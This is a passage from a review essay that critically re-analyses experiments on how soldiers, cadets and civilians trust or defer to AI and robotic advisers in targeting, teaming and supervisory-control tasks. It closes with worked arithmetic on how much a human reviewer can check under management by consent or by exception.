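| Changed to the right answer (remainder) | 29 | 78 |

If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, the AI had agreed with a correct answer in about 199 of their 229 cases of "aversion". In the other 30, a cadet rejected correct advice. On these figures, the cadets rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them (30 of 59 cases). The same calculation for the civilians, who were right 52% of the time during practice, gives about 80% (304 of 382). The prediction that Kahn and colleagues gave up may therefore have been right.

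The estimate for the cadets, however, depends heavily on the accuracy assumed. They would have rejected only a quarter of the helpful advice at 85% accuracy, but more than 60% of it at 70% accuracy. The practice trials had no time limit, so they are a rough guide at best.

The last row of the table matters more for calibration. The civilians changed right answers to wrong ones 143 times and wrong answers to right ones only about 78 times. The cadets made about 20 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones. Because random assignment would not have split the advice exactly in half, the remainders could be off by about 40 for the civilians and 20 for the cadets. Even so, the advice clearly made the civilians less accurate, while it had little net effect on the cadets' accuracy. This is better evidence for the cadets' judgment than the gap in automation bias, because someone who ignores all advice would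 also score well on that measure.

### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions makes cadets better users of these systems, though they say they cannot prove it. In their regression, only membership of the West Point group predicted who followed wrong advice. Background in AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores did not, so the regression offers little support for the idea that teaching about AI helped.

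Horowitz and Kahn reported that, in their full sample of 9,000, people with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards aversion, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A straight-line regression could miss this pattern, because a single coefficient for a curve that rises and then falls may well come out near zero.

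The civilians answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many students. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. But if a small amount of knowledge changes how people treat advice, as Horowitz and Kahn found, young civilians surveyed in 2025 might have behaved differently. The cadets were also American and 72% male, while the young civilians came from nine countries and were 43% male, although the regression adjusted for sex.

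A simpler possibility is that many of the civilians were guessing, and so had no strong reason to prefer their own answers to the AI's. They scored 52% in practice, which is about chance with two options, even though they received immediate feedback. Either many of them did not understand the task or they were not trying very hard. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five trials measure skill coarsely and provide little information about effort. Comparing first-year with final-year cadets, or cadets before and after a course on AI, would test the effect of training much better.

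Horowitz and Kahn originally justified using civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point result counts against that assumption, whatever caused the difference.

### Who gave the advice and how well tested it was

Whether the teammate was human or AI made almost no difference to the cadets, who changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. They responded much more to the description of its testing. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the teammate had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Among the matched civilians, the two rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (These rates come from the paper's text, not its tables, so the contrasts are safer to use than the levels.)

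Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but the "extensively tested" teammate in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets responded to a statement about reliability that they could not verify. This result could help an army argue for honest test reports or help a contractor sell a bad product.

The attitude questions help explain why the two groups behaved so differently despite having nearly the same average trust. Among civilians, 26.6 percentage points more agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among cadets, 6.9 points more disagreed than agreed. The cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous, but they found it less sinister and more beneficial, and these answers largely cancelled out in the index. The accuracy question is probably more relevant than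 the average for predicting who will follow advice.

### Israeli personnel and the source of a strike recommendation

The aircraft task leaves out the people who might die if the participant agrees with the software, but *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, includes them. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting.

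The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, outlines an experiment in which participants would receive intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts and assess it. The team wanted to know whether participants would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

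Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the essay, more detailed information closed the gap between the two sources, but the abstract claims only that explanatory features reduced it. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the essay nor the abstract gives the size of any of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much they would matter in a headquarters.

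Participants may have had good reason to set a higher bar for AI. They may have thought that a human officer would notice signs that software overlooks, or that somebody should be answerable if the target turned out to be a family home. If intelligence from AI really is less reliable, it makes sense to be more cautious about it, and for that caution to grow with the number of civilians at risk. The higher bar would be an error only if the AI was at least as accurate as the human analysts and participants had reason to believe so.

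Officers who prefer human sources may still approve AI recommendations almost automatically, which is what worries critics of these systems. The reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets, concern this problem. Suppose officers approve 97% of strikes that human analysts recommend and 92% of those that an AI recommends. They show algorithm aversion by the study's standard, yet they refuse only 8% of the AI's recommendations. The difference between the two approval rates doesn't measure how high either rate is. An experiment could measure near-automatic approval by including recommendations that a careful reader should refuse and counting how many of these the officers approve.

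The gap could also have closed in more than one way. As an invented example, if approval was 60% for human intelligence and 50% for AI, extra detail could have raised approval for AI to 60% or lowered approval for human intelligence to 50%. In the first case, better explanations lead to more strikes, and in the second to fewer. According to the abstract, the explanatory features encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which would be good in either case. But an army that adds such features because they reduce aversion should find out whether they will raise or lower approvals, and whether any additional approvals go to the right targets.

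### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. They played gunners who used a remote weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from a shelter 500 metres away. Each trainee could watch the target themselves in 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds, and either clicked the mouse to fire or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positive identification of hostile intent, and their briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

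In one series of clips, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera and approached a colleague. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and correct or incorrect captions in the style of Athena AI, a commercial program that detects and classifies objects on a screen. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it obeyed the rules of engagement and the laws of war, which meant firing at a person who posed a genuine threat and holding fire otherwise.

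The team estimated four models, one for each series at higher and lower video resolution. The labels made no statistically significant difference in any of them, but what the stranger was carrying often did. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on what they saw and gave the labels no detectable weight. They suggest that optimists and pessimists about military AI may both be wrong to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

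### How often the trainees were right

The published estimates can be used to check the idea that trainees ignored the labels because they could see well enough without them. If the models are ordinary logistic regressions, as is usual for this kind of choice experiment, the estimates convert into the share of correct decisions. For a stranger with a camera at higher resolution, the intercept of 0.84 plus the camera effect of −1.72 gives −0.88, or 29% correct.

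| Clip | Object carried | Correct at higher resolution | Correct at lower resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger leaves a cabin | Rifle | 93% | 82% |
| Stranger leaves a cabin | Camera | 29% | 14% |
| Stranger walks past | Gun | 96% | 98% |
| Stranger walks past | Phone | 94% | 87% |

In the second series, the trainees were nearly always right, so labels could not have helped much. But in the first series, most of them apparently shot the person with the camera. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper by the same team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), limits the finding to simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. This account fits the first series poorly because, although the trainees may well have felt confident, they were mostly wrong in the clips with the camera. A correct label could have saved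 a civilian in those clips, but the estimates suggest that it did not.

That makes the experiment more worrying than the paper suggests. Perhaps the trainees had decided to fire before reading the caption, or an unknown person approaching a colleague looked hostile to them regardless of the caption.

### Whether 81 trainees were enough

A nonsignificant result does not rule out a large effect. The trainees made 972 decisions, or about 160 for each type of label in each series, before the split by resolution. A study needs roughly 350 independent decisions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 30% to 40%. It needs even more when the same person makes several of the decisions, because those are not fully independent.

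The standard errors in the first series at higher resolution are compatible both with correct labels making the right decision about 18 percentage points more likely than incorrect labels when the stranger held a camera, and with correct labels making it about 12 points less likely. Either effect would matter a great deal on a battlefield. The models also estimate a single label effect for rifles and cameras together, so they would understate a benefit confined to the camera clips, because most people were right about the rifle clips anyway.

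Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about such systems is premature and that some of the optimism may be unfounded. The data are too limited to support the first claim. Labels did not overwhelm the trainees' judgment, which is evidence against the most extreme fears of blind obedience, but a moderate automation bias remains quite possible.

Dobos and colleagues also suggest that the result arose because they had told participants the labels could be wrong. Such a warning may well make people give advice less weight, and an army would presumably issue one too. But the warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues also said it could make mistakes, and civilians still gave way to it more often than not.

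If correct and incorrect captions were about equally common, as the design implies, trainees had nothing to gain from following them. Ignoring every caption would have been a sound strategy in this experiment, but it might be a bad one with a real system that was right 95% of the time.

### Why the results differ

| | Kahn and colleagues | *Black Box Warfare* | Dobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
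| Evidence besides the advice | A brief view of the aircraft | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Live view of the person |
| First answer before the advice | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Correct answer exists | Yes | Not for the choice as a whole | Yes |
| Human source for comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meaning of aversion | Failing to follow correct advice | Approving fewer strikes on AI intelligence | Not measured |

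Much of the difference probably comes from what people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the stranger until they fired, so a caption only added to what was already visible. The cadets saw an aircraft for a few seconds and sometimes changed their minds. An officer who reads an intelligence summary has no independent view of the target and can judge only the summary and its source, so the source has far more influence. The civilians in the drone experiments, who could no longer see the mark they had to remember, deferred to the advice most often. This ordering suggests that being able to see the target matters, but the experiments also differed in participants, stakes and advice, so only a study that varied only what people could see could confirm it.

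Kahn and colleagues recorded each participant's first answer, so they could see every change and whether it helped. Their method may also have made participants more stubborn, because they had committed to a choice and the screen reminded them of it before they answered again. In the Australian study, the captions were part of the scene from the start, so the researchers could only compare average accuracy. If a caption had persuaded ten trainees to hold fire correctly and ten others to hold fire when they should have shot, the average would not have changed.

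Automation bias and algorithm aversion, in the sense of mistakes, are also hard to score when there is no agreed right answer. Participants can be marked right or wrong when they identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, or an object as a rifle or a camera. But whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths it will cause depends on a judgment about military advantage, on which experienced officers disagree. For such questions, researchers can still measure how responses differ between two groups who got the same kind of information from different sources.

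The two studies disagree about aversion largely because they define it differently. The Israeli study compares AI with human sources, and by that standard the West Point cadets showed no aversion, since they changed their answers at least as often for the AI. The West Point definition requires correct advice, so it can't be applied to the Israeli participants. Both findings could hold for all soldiers, who might treat human and AI advice alike when they identify an aircraft but prefer human advice when civilians will die. The stronger preference for human sources when collateral damage was high lends some support to this explanation.

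None of the three experiments let participants learn from experience how reliable the system was. In the two that had correct answers, the AI performed no better than chance, so it poorly represents any system an army would buy. The experiments therefore don't show whether soldiers who have worked with a good system for months still notice when it fails, which is an important question for commanders.

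### Claims to be first

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim is defensible only if read narrowly, because Dobos and colleagues had already shown future officers wrong AI output and measured the effect on their decisions. They ran their sessions on 21 August and 18 September 2024, about eight months before the West Point survey, following a pilot study in 2023. The West Point study added a record of individual people changing a right answer to a wrong one.

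The claim would be wrong by at least 17 years if it covered experiments on military trust in automated agents in general. In *Automated Intelligent Agents*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Colebank (2008) tested 36 serving American officers, 27 of them from the Navy, with an average age of almost 32. Twelve teams of three fought a simulated fire, with each officer controlling some of the trucks and a fourth player supplying the fuel. In one round, the fourth player was a colleague in the same room. In the other, the officers believed that an automated agent had taken over, but the same colleague was secretly playing from another room, which makes this a Wizard of Oz study.

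The officers reported less confidence in the supposed agent than in the human, although the fuel player followed the same script in both rounds. Of the 25 comments about the agent in the discussions afterwards, 21 were negative. The officers also sent it less unprompted information, 0.07 messages a minute against 0.18 for the human. This was the only significant result among a dozen comparisons of message types, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Team performance was no worse overall. Colebank also counted how often officers gave orders to trucks assigned to another role, and concluded that lower trust in the agent had changed how the teams divided the work.

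The thesis does not address wrong targeting advice, so it does not refute Kahn and colleagues. It also does not cleanly show that officers distrust machines, because the fuel player's behavior differed in one respect. The player sent a few messages to keep up appearances when presented as a human, but none when presented as the agent. Officers who depended on the player for fuel might have complained just as much about a human lieutenant who never replied.

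## Experiments that vary the rank or role of the person and the agent

The advisers in the targeting experiments had no rank, so participants could overrule a robot or ignore a caption without disobeying anyone. The "computers are social actors" hypothesis predicts that people would defer more to an agent with a senior title, but few experiments have tested this. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Hou, Cheon and Jung, describes the role of power in the field as pervasive but largely unexplored.

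Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, based their prediction on research on small military teams. Soldiers often trust a superior at first because of rank, and only later because the superior has proved dependable. Gall and Stanton therefore expected people to accept more recommendations from high-ranked agents than from low-ranked ones if the agents looked human, but expected rank to make no difference if the agents looked like machines.

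### Stars on a teammate's shirt

The 31 participants, recruited through Facebook, played an air-traffic control game. They guided passenger jets and supply drones to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and a zone of enemy fire. After two practice rounds, everyone received the rank of two stars, however well they had played. An artificial teammate then recommended routes, and participants could accept, reject or ignore each recommendation, or steer the aircraft themselves.

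Each participant played 24 trials, four with each of six teammates. Three looked like men in army-green shirts and greeted the participant aloud, while the other three looked like machines and stayed silent. Each set had a one-star, a two-star and a three-star agent. All six had false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%, so a participant who cared only about accuracy had no reason to prefer any of them.

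Participants accepted recommendations more readily from lower-ranked agents. The odds of acceptance were 1.53 times as high for the one-star human-like agent as for the three-star one. Among the machine-like agents, the odds were 1.68 times as high for one star and 1.86 times as high for two stars as for three. The results gave more support to the prediction about appearance. Among three-star agents, the odds for the machine-like one were 0.69 times those for the human-like one.

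Gall and Stanton describe their odds ratios as how many times more likely people were to trust an agent, but the differences in probability are smaller. Their main regression implies that, on an easy passenger mission, people accepted about 31% of recommendations from the three-star human-like agent and 41% from the one-star version. On a hard mission, the figures fall to about 16% and 23%, so difficulty mattered more than rank.

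Among the machine-like agents, nearly all of the one-star agent's advantage in the same regression came from missions carrying supplies. Its odds of acceptance were about 2.3 times those of the three-star agent in those missions and 1.1 times when passengers were aboard. Rank therefore seems to have mattered less for these agents when lives were at stake.

### What the game counted as trust

The researchers counted the 1,688 recommendations that participants accepted during the game as trust. They counted the other 6,507 responses as a lack of trust, whether the participant rejected the advice, ignored it or took manual control. This measure would therefore misclassify players who took manual control simply because they enjoyed steering.

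This way of counting could account for much of the rank effect. Each rank appeared in 248 trials, but the game recorded 3,231 responses with three-star agents and 2,235 with one-star agents. If participants had accepted the same number of recommendations from every rank (about 563), the unequal totals alone would have made the odds of acceptance 1.6 times as high for one-star agents as for three-star agents, close to the reported effect. People may have taken manual control more often with three-star agents, possibly out of distrust, or the game may have produced more recommendations in those trials for reasons unrelated to trust. The published totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

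The regression also treats more than 8,000 responses as independent, although they came from only 31 people. Its very small p-values therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

It is also unclear how much attention participants paid to the stars, which were not visible during play. After each trial, participants rated whether their teammate was a leader or a follower, and the average ratings for the six agents ranged only from 3.75 to 3.95 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.921). Gall and Stanton suspect that people were rating the teammate's play rather than its rank. Some comments do mention rank, including one from a participant who trusted the stars at first and later went by the situation.

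That comment fits the idea that people come to trust an agent's track record instead of its rank. But all six agents were equally reliable, so this would explain why a preference for three stars disappeared, not why it reversed. Explaining the reversal requires another factor, such as disappointment. Another participant blamed a teammate because they had "expected more from 3-star agents". This reaction resembles the "perfect automation" schema of Dzindolet and colleagues.

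The experiment included no human teammates with stars, so it can't show whether people treat a three-star agent differently from a three-star officer. The agents also never gave orders and had no power to reward or punish anyone. At most, the result shows that a badge of rank does not make an agent more persuasive to civilians.

### Who gets the blame

After each trial, participants rated how far the agent was to blame for errors and problems. These averages combine the paper's figures for the four kinds of mission:

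| Blame on the agent (1 to 7) | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 2.93 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| Machine-like | 3.22 | 3.01 | 3.19 |

Participants blamed the three-star human-like agent 0.62 points more than the one-star version (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 1.15). More than half of this gap came from hard missions with passengers. Rank made little difference to how much participants blamed the machine-like agents.

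Gall and Stanton conclude that people apply human social rules to human-like agents, because blame follows much the same pattern among employees and bosses. However, the three human-like agents also differed in eye colour, hair colour and hairstyle, while the machine-like agents were identical apart from their stars. The blame gap appeared only among the human-like agents, so these differences in appearance might have caused it.

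The paper also claims that people paired with low-ranked human-like agents accepted more of the blame themselves. But participants answered questions only about their partner. Someone who blames the agent less may blame the difficulty of the mission, bad luck or the programmer rather than themselves.

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) provides better evidence about status, because its participants clearly noticed it. In the experiment, 292 students collected parts for remote-control devices with a partner called Chip, who was a man, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. The written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate. Students with a supervisor rated their own leadership at 3.58 out of 7, compared with 4.54 for those with a subordinate.

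This was a Wizard of Oz study. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected that it was not autonomous, but leaving them out did not change the pattern of results.

The researchers built five problems into the task, such as too few connectors of the right colour. They measured reliance by watching videos and counting how often a student failed to consult Chip when Chip had better information. The students then rated their own responsibility and how much credit and blame Chip deserved.

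| | Robot supervisor | Robot peer | Robot subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the robot (1 to 5) | 4.41 | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Credit to the robot (1 to 7) | 4.08 | 4.39 | 4.47 |
| Blame on the robot (1 to 7) | 3.83 | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| Own sense of responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

The robot received more blame and less credit when it had the supervisor title, and both differences were statistically significant. The title did not increase reliance, which was already near the top of the scale and could not rise much.

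Hinds and colleagues compare the robot to the undeserving boss in the *Dilbert* cartoons. The script supports this reading, because Chip began every session by asking the student what was first on the list, and the student then set the pace. A supervisor who behaves like an assistant may well annoy people, whether robot or human. Human supervisors also received slightly more blame (3.50) than human peers (3.12) or subordinates (3.20). The experiment had only about 32 students in each of its nine conditions, too few to show whether people are harsher on a robot boss than on a human one.

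Students rated their own responsibility higher on average with the machine-like robot (5.02) than with the human-like one (4.64). The highest average, 5.24, came from students whose machine-like robot was their subordinate. An army that wants operators to feel responsible might therefore do better with a robot that looks like equipment, although the students' task, sorting parts, was very different from combat.

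In *Effect of relative status on responsibility attributions in human–robot collaboration*, Lei and Rau (2021) had 54 students choose product posters with Nao, a small humanoid robot that acted as their supervisor, peer or subordinate. The students then divided responsibility for success or failure between themselves and the robot. They took credit for success whatever the robot's role, but they blamed the robot for failure when it was their supervisor and themselves when it was a peer or subordinate.

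The effect of status was stronger among students with a higher *power distance orientation*, meaning they were more accepting of unequal authority. This complicates the explanation given by Gall and Stanton, who attribute their results partly to low power distance. They argue that people who dislike top-down orders resist high-ranked agents and place blame higher up the hierarchy. Their participants had a low average score of 2.91 out of 7, but the study didn't compare people with high and low scores, so the average can't explain the effect of rank.

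Results from the three experiments were more consistent for blame than for influence. In all three, people blamed the agent more when it held a higher position, except when it looked like a machine in the air-traffic game. Neither of the two experiments that measured behaviour found that people followed the agent more when it was more senior.

### Practising because a robot says so

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested how long people would keep working when a robot instructed them to. Participants searched low-resolution radar images for hostile vehicles to practice for a test they could take when they felt ready. A coach named Alex reported how well they had done on each image.

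When participants asked to move on to the test, the coach told them to continue practising. It repeated this more forcefully at the next three requests, finally calling more practice "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers adapted the prompts from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urged people to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. The researchers also showed participants invented scores just above the pass mark, which gave them reason to think they were ready.

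In the first study, the coach for the 60 civilians was a human, a Nao robot or a Roomba vacuum cleaner modified with a camera and a printed shell. The coach was either in the room or on live video. The second study involved 91 US Air Force Academy cadets and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The robots ran a program and had no hidden operator. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first and fifth requests.

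| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | not used | 7.8 minutes |

Participants practised for about nine minutes before first asking to stop, so the robots' prompts roughly doubled their practice. Each prompt from a robot added just under two and a half minutes of practice on average, compared with more than five minutes for each prompt from a human. The maximum of 11 minutes of compliance with a robot given in the abstract is the highest group average, so some individuals must have continued longer. Two civilians ignored every prompt from the Roomba.

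Neither a more human appearance nor a larger body made the robots more effective. Civilians complied for longer when the coach was in the room (15.6 minutes) than on video (11.7 minutes), but with only ten people in each condition, the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

The experiment is a weak test of obedience because the request was harmless and perhaps even helpful. Participants who were told they should practise more may have continued because they believed it. Unlike Milgram's participants, they did not have to weigh the instructions against another person's pain. The experiment also had no condition without a coach, so a line of text on the screen might have kept people working just as long.

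Haring and colleagues expected cadets, who live under a chain of command, to comply more than civilians. With the robots, cadets continued for an average of 9.3 minutes and civilians for 9.7. With the human coach, cadets continued about 28% longer than civilians. The civilians' coach was one of the researchers, while the cadets' coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the cadets in the study were probably in their first year. The cadets may therefore have deferred to her as a real superior in their own institution, and deferred less to a robot with no authority of its own. This is speculative, because each study had only one human coach and the two could have differed in many other ways.

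*Expert Power Dynamics in Human–Robot Team Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that would allow a fairer comparison. Pairs of cadets rank items for survival in a desert, first separately and then together, with advice from a designated expert. The expert is either a human or a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, and the cadets meet it in person or in virtual reality. The researchers can compare the cadets' answers with a ranking by specialists to check whether deferring to the expert improves them.

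### Fire orders from a human, a robot and a computer voice

Camacho, Bolton and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot study, *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, that simulated target engagement by a tank crew. The participants were five students, five officer trainees and four active-duty soldiers. Each completed 54 missions and had 20 seconds in each to decide whether to click on an enemy robot or drone. The orders came in turn from a human, a Nao robot and an automated computer voice. The researchers told participants that an order could be wrong and that they should use their own judgment.

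The researchers recorded accuracy but did not report how often participants obeyed. Participants made the right decision about firing in 93% to 97% of missions. With 18 missions for each source of orders, the difference between 93% and 97% is less than one mission per person.

The soldiers and officer trainees waited for the full order before firing, while the students mostly ignored the orders and fired as they saw fit. When one scenario's order called for heavy machine-gun fire close to friendly troops, trained participants recognised that they should not shoot. Military training may therefore make people more likely to listen to an order without making them obey it blindly. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, however, because there were only four soldiers and no count of refusals.

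The comparison between the sources is even less reliable. Nao failed in 96 of its 252 missions (38%) because of faulty voice recognition, so comparing it with the human was hardly fair. Its eyes turned red or green to show whether to fire, but participants watched the targets and never looked at it. The workload results also conflict. In one place the paper reports that overall workload was lowest with the robot, and in another that it was highest. Camacho and colleagues call for further work with more participants.

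### Different positions in the same crew

Crew members' positions may also affect how they judge an agent. In one experiment, 22 teams of three carried out reconnaissance missions in the video game *Minecraft*. Two members of each team each supervised a robotic combat vehicle, while the third coordinated the mission from their reports. Hidden experimenters performed the vehicles' autonomous functions. After each of six phases, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they could rely on their vehicle, each teammate and the whole team.

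The published analysis covers only the two operators, so it can't show whether someone who only hears about a vehicle trusts it less than someone who supervises it. In the third phase, one vehicle usually broke down and the other had to go and help. First operators' trust in their vehicle fell from 6.14 to 4.95, and second operators' trust fell from 6.45 to 5.64. The second operator's vehicle was the one that broke down in 18 of the 22 teams, so the larger drop came mostly from people whose own vehicle still worked.

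The researchers concluded that only the first operators had lost trust, perhaps because they had to interrupt their work for the rescue. But the second operators' ratings fell too, and the two roles did not differ significantly in how their ratings changed from phase to phase. The roles may differ, but this experiment does not establish that they do.

Trust in the vehicles had recovered by the fifth phase, and trust in the team as a whole never changed significantly. This is an example of what Lee and See call specificity, since the operators lowered their trust in the vehicles but not in the people working with them.

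### Feeling like the author of an action

Blame ratings record what people say about responsibility after the event. Psychologists also study the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), this feeling depends on the links from intention to action and from action to effect. It is stronger when the effect matches what the person expected.

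Researchers often measure a person's sense of agency indirectly, by asking them to estimate time. The person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the tone voluntarily, which psychologists call *intentional binding*. Suppose the true delay is 500 milliseconds, and someone estimates 350 after a free choice but 430 after following an order. A researcher would interpret the extra 80 milliseconds as a weaker sense of agency.

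One advantage of the method is that people are unlikely to alter a time estimate to make themselves look better. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) also found that people's estimates of the interval grew steadily longer as automation increased and they had less actual control. The estimates also correlated with how much control people said they had, although the paper cites other work that casts doubt on this link.

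Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency. The main alternative explanation is that people judge two events as closer together in time whenever they see one as the cause of the other, whether or not they intended it. A voluntary key press is a clear cause, so the two explanations usually predict the same result.

*The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control* (Caspar, Desantis and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants learned which of two tones followed each of two finger movements. Later, when a participant moved a finger, a robot hand moved either the same finger or a different one, and then a tone played. Binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect, was stronger for the expected tone than for the unexpected one, but only when the robot hand had moved the same finger.

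The researchers argue that people monitor every step between their action and its result, so an odd step weakens their sense of agency. But participants chose and made their own movements in every condition, and only the events that followed became more or less predictable. The experiment may therefore have measured expectation rather than the sense of agency. Either way, a machine that carries out an instruction in an unexpected way could make its operator feel less connected to the result.

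Orders can have a similar effect between people. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent (here a person who carries out orders) and victim. The commander coerced the agent into giving the victim painful shocks. Agents showed a weaker sense of agency when they acted under orders than when they chose freely, and commanders also showed a reduced sense of agency. The sense of agency that agents lose under orders therefore does not simply pass to the commander. The study inferred sense of agency from time estimates, which can't establish how much responsibility either person would accept.

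*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) extends this design to machines. Participants could earn a little money by having someone receive a mildly painful shock. As commanders, they decided for themselves and sent the order to another person or to a robot that did not look human. As intermediaries, they passed on an order from the experimenter. The study included the robot because of a theory that people feel less agency when they act through someone with intentions of their own, since they also mentally represent what that person might do. If so, a robot that seems to have no intentions should not reduce their sense of agency.

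If the theory is right, a commander who sends a simple robot should feel more strongly that they caused the result than one who sends a soldier. This prediction contradicts the common fear that machines distance commanders from killing. The automation findings support that fear, since people felt less in control as the system did more of the work. Both could be true if the effect depends on how much the machine decides. A commander's sense of agency might stay intact when the robot only carries out an order but weaken when it also chooses the target.

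## Experiments in which a person approves or vetoes what the agent has chosen

When the agent chooses the target or the route, its human supervisor can only approve the choice or stop it. Engineers have two standard ways to arrange this, which differ mainly in what happens when the supervisor does nothing.

### Approving first or vetoing in time

Under *management by consent*, the agent chooses an action, shows it to the reviewer and carries it out only if the reviewer approves. Under *management by exception*, the agent announces the action it has chosen and carries it out unless the reviewer vetoes it within a set time.

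Consent and exception are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, adapts the scale for a missile control system. The advisers in the targeting experiments reached level 4 at most, where the computer suggests one option and leaves the rest to the person.

If the reviewer is distracted, an agent that needs consent may miss its chance to act, while one managed by exception, which acts unless vetoed, goes ahead unchecked. Air defence tends to use management by exception because a missile can arrive before anyone has reviewed the response. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, operators of the US Patriot system in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

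In some tasks, any human intervention does harm. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Whether a reviewer improves the outcome depends on how much they can check and how well they check it.

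### What a reviewer can check in an hour

Suppose an agent proposes 60 actions an hour, and six of them are wrong. A careful check takes three minutes, so a reviewer can check 20 proposals an hour. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong proposals they check and doesn't reject any right ones. If they pick the 20 at random, two will be wrong on average, and the reviewer will stop 1.6 of those.

| What happens to the other 40 proposals | Right actions taken | Wrong actions taken |
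|---|---|---|
| They wait (consent) | 18 | 0.4 |
| The reviewer approves them unread (consent) | 54 | 4.4 |
| They go ahead when the time runs out (exception) | 54 | 4.4 |
| No reviewer at all | 54 | 6 |

Consent is much safer in the first row only because two-thirds of the agent's work never gets done. A headquarters that bought the agent for its speed is unlikely to tolerate that for long. Once the reviewer starts approving proposals unread to clear the queue, consent gives the same result as exception, and the reviewer prevents only about a quarter of the wrong actions.

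Checking every proposal briefly can stop more wrong actions than checking a third of them carefully. If the reviewer spent one minute on each proposal and caught 40% of the wrong ones, 3.6 wrong actions would get through instead of 4.4. The benefit depends on how fast the catch rate falls as checks get shorter, which an army would have to measure for its own task.

The time allowed for each proposal is a separate limit. A reviewer who needs three minutes to check a proposal can't do so in a ten-second veto window, even if the agent makes only one proposal all day. Uneven arrivals can also leave too little time. If 20 proposals an hour arrive at random and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer has 20 minutes to spare. Yet two out of three proposals will arrive while the reviewer is busy, and proposals will wait an average of two minutes before a check begins. With a one-minute veto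 window, many of the proposed actions would go ahead before anyone had looked at them.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many uncrewed aircraft one operator can supervise. When the model included the time that aircraft spend waiting for the operator, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Most of this delay occurred because operators had lost situation awareness and did not realise that an aircraft needed them. Under management by exception, most actions need no response, which should shorten the queue, but such waiting still reduced predicted capacity by 36%.

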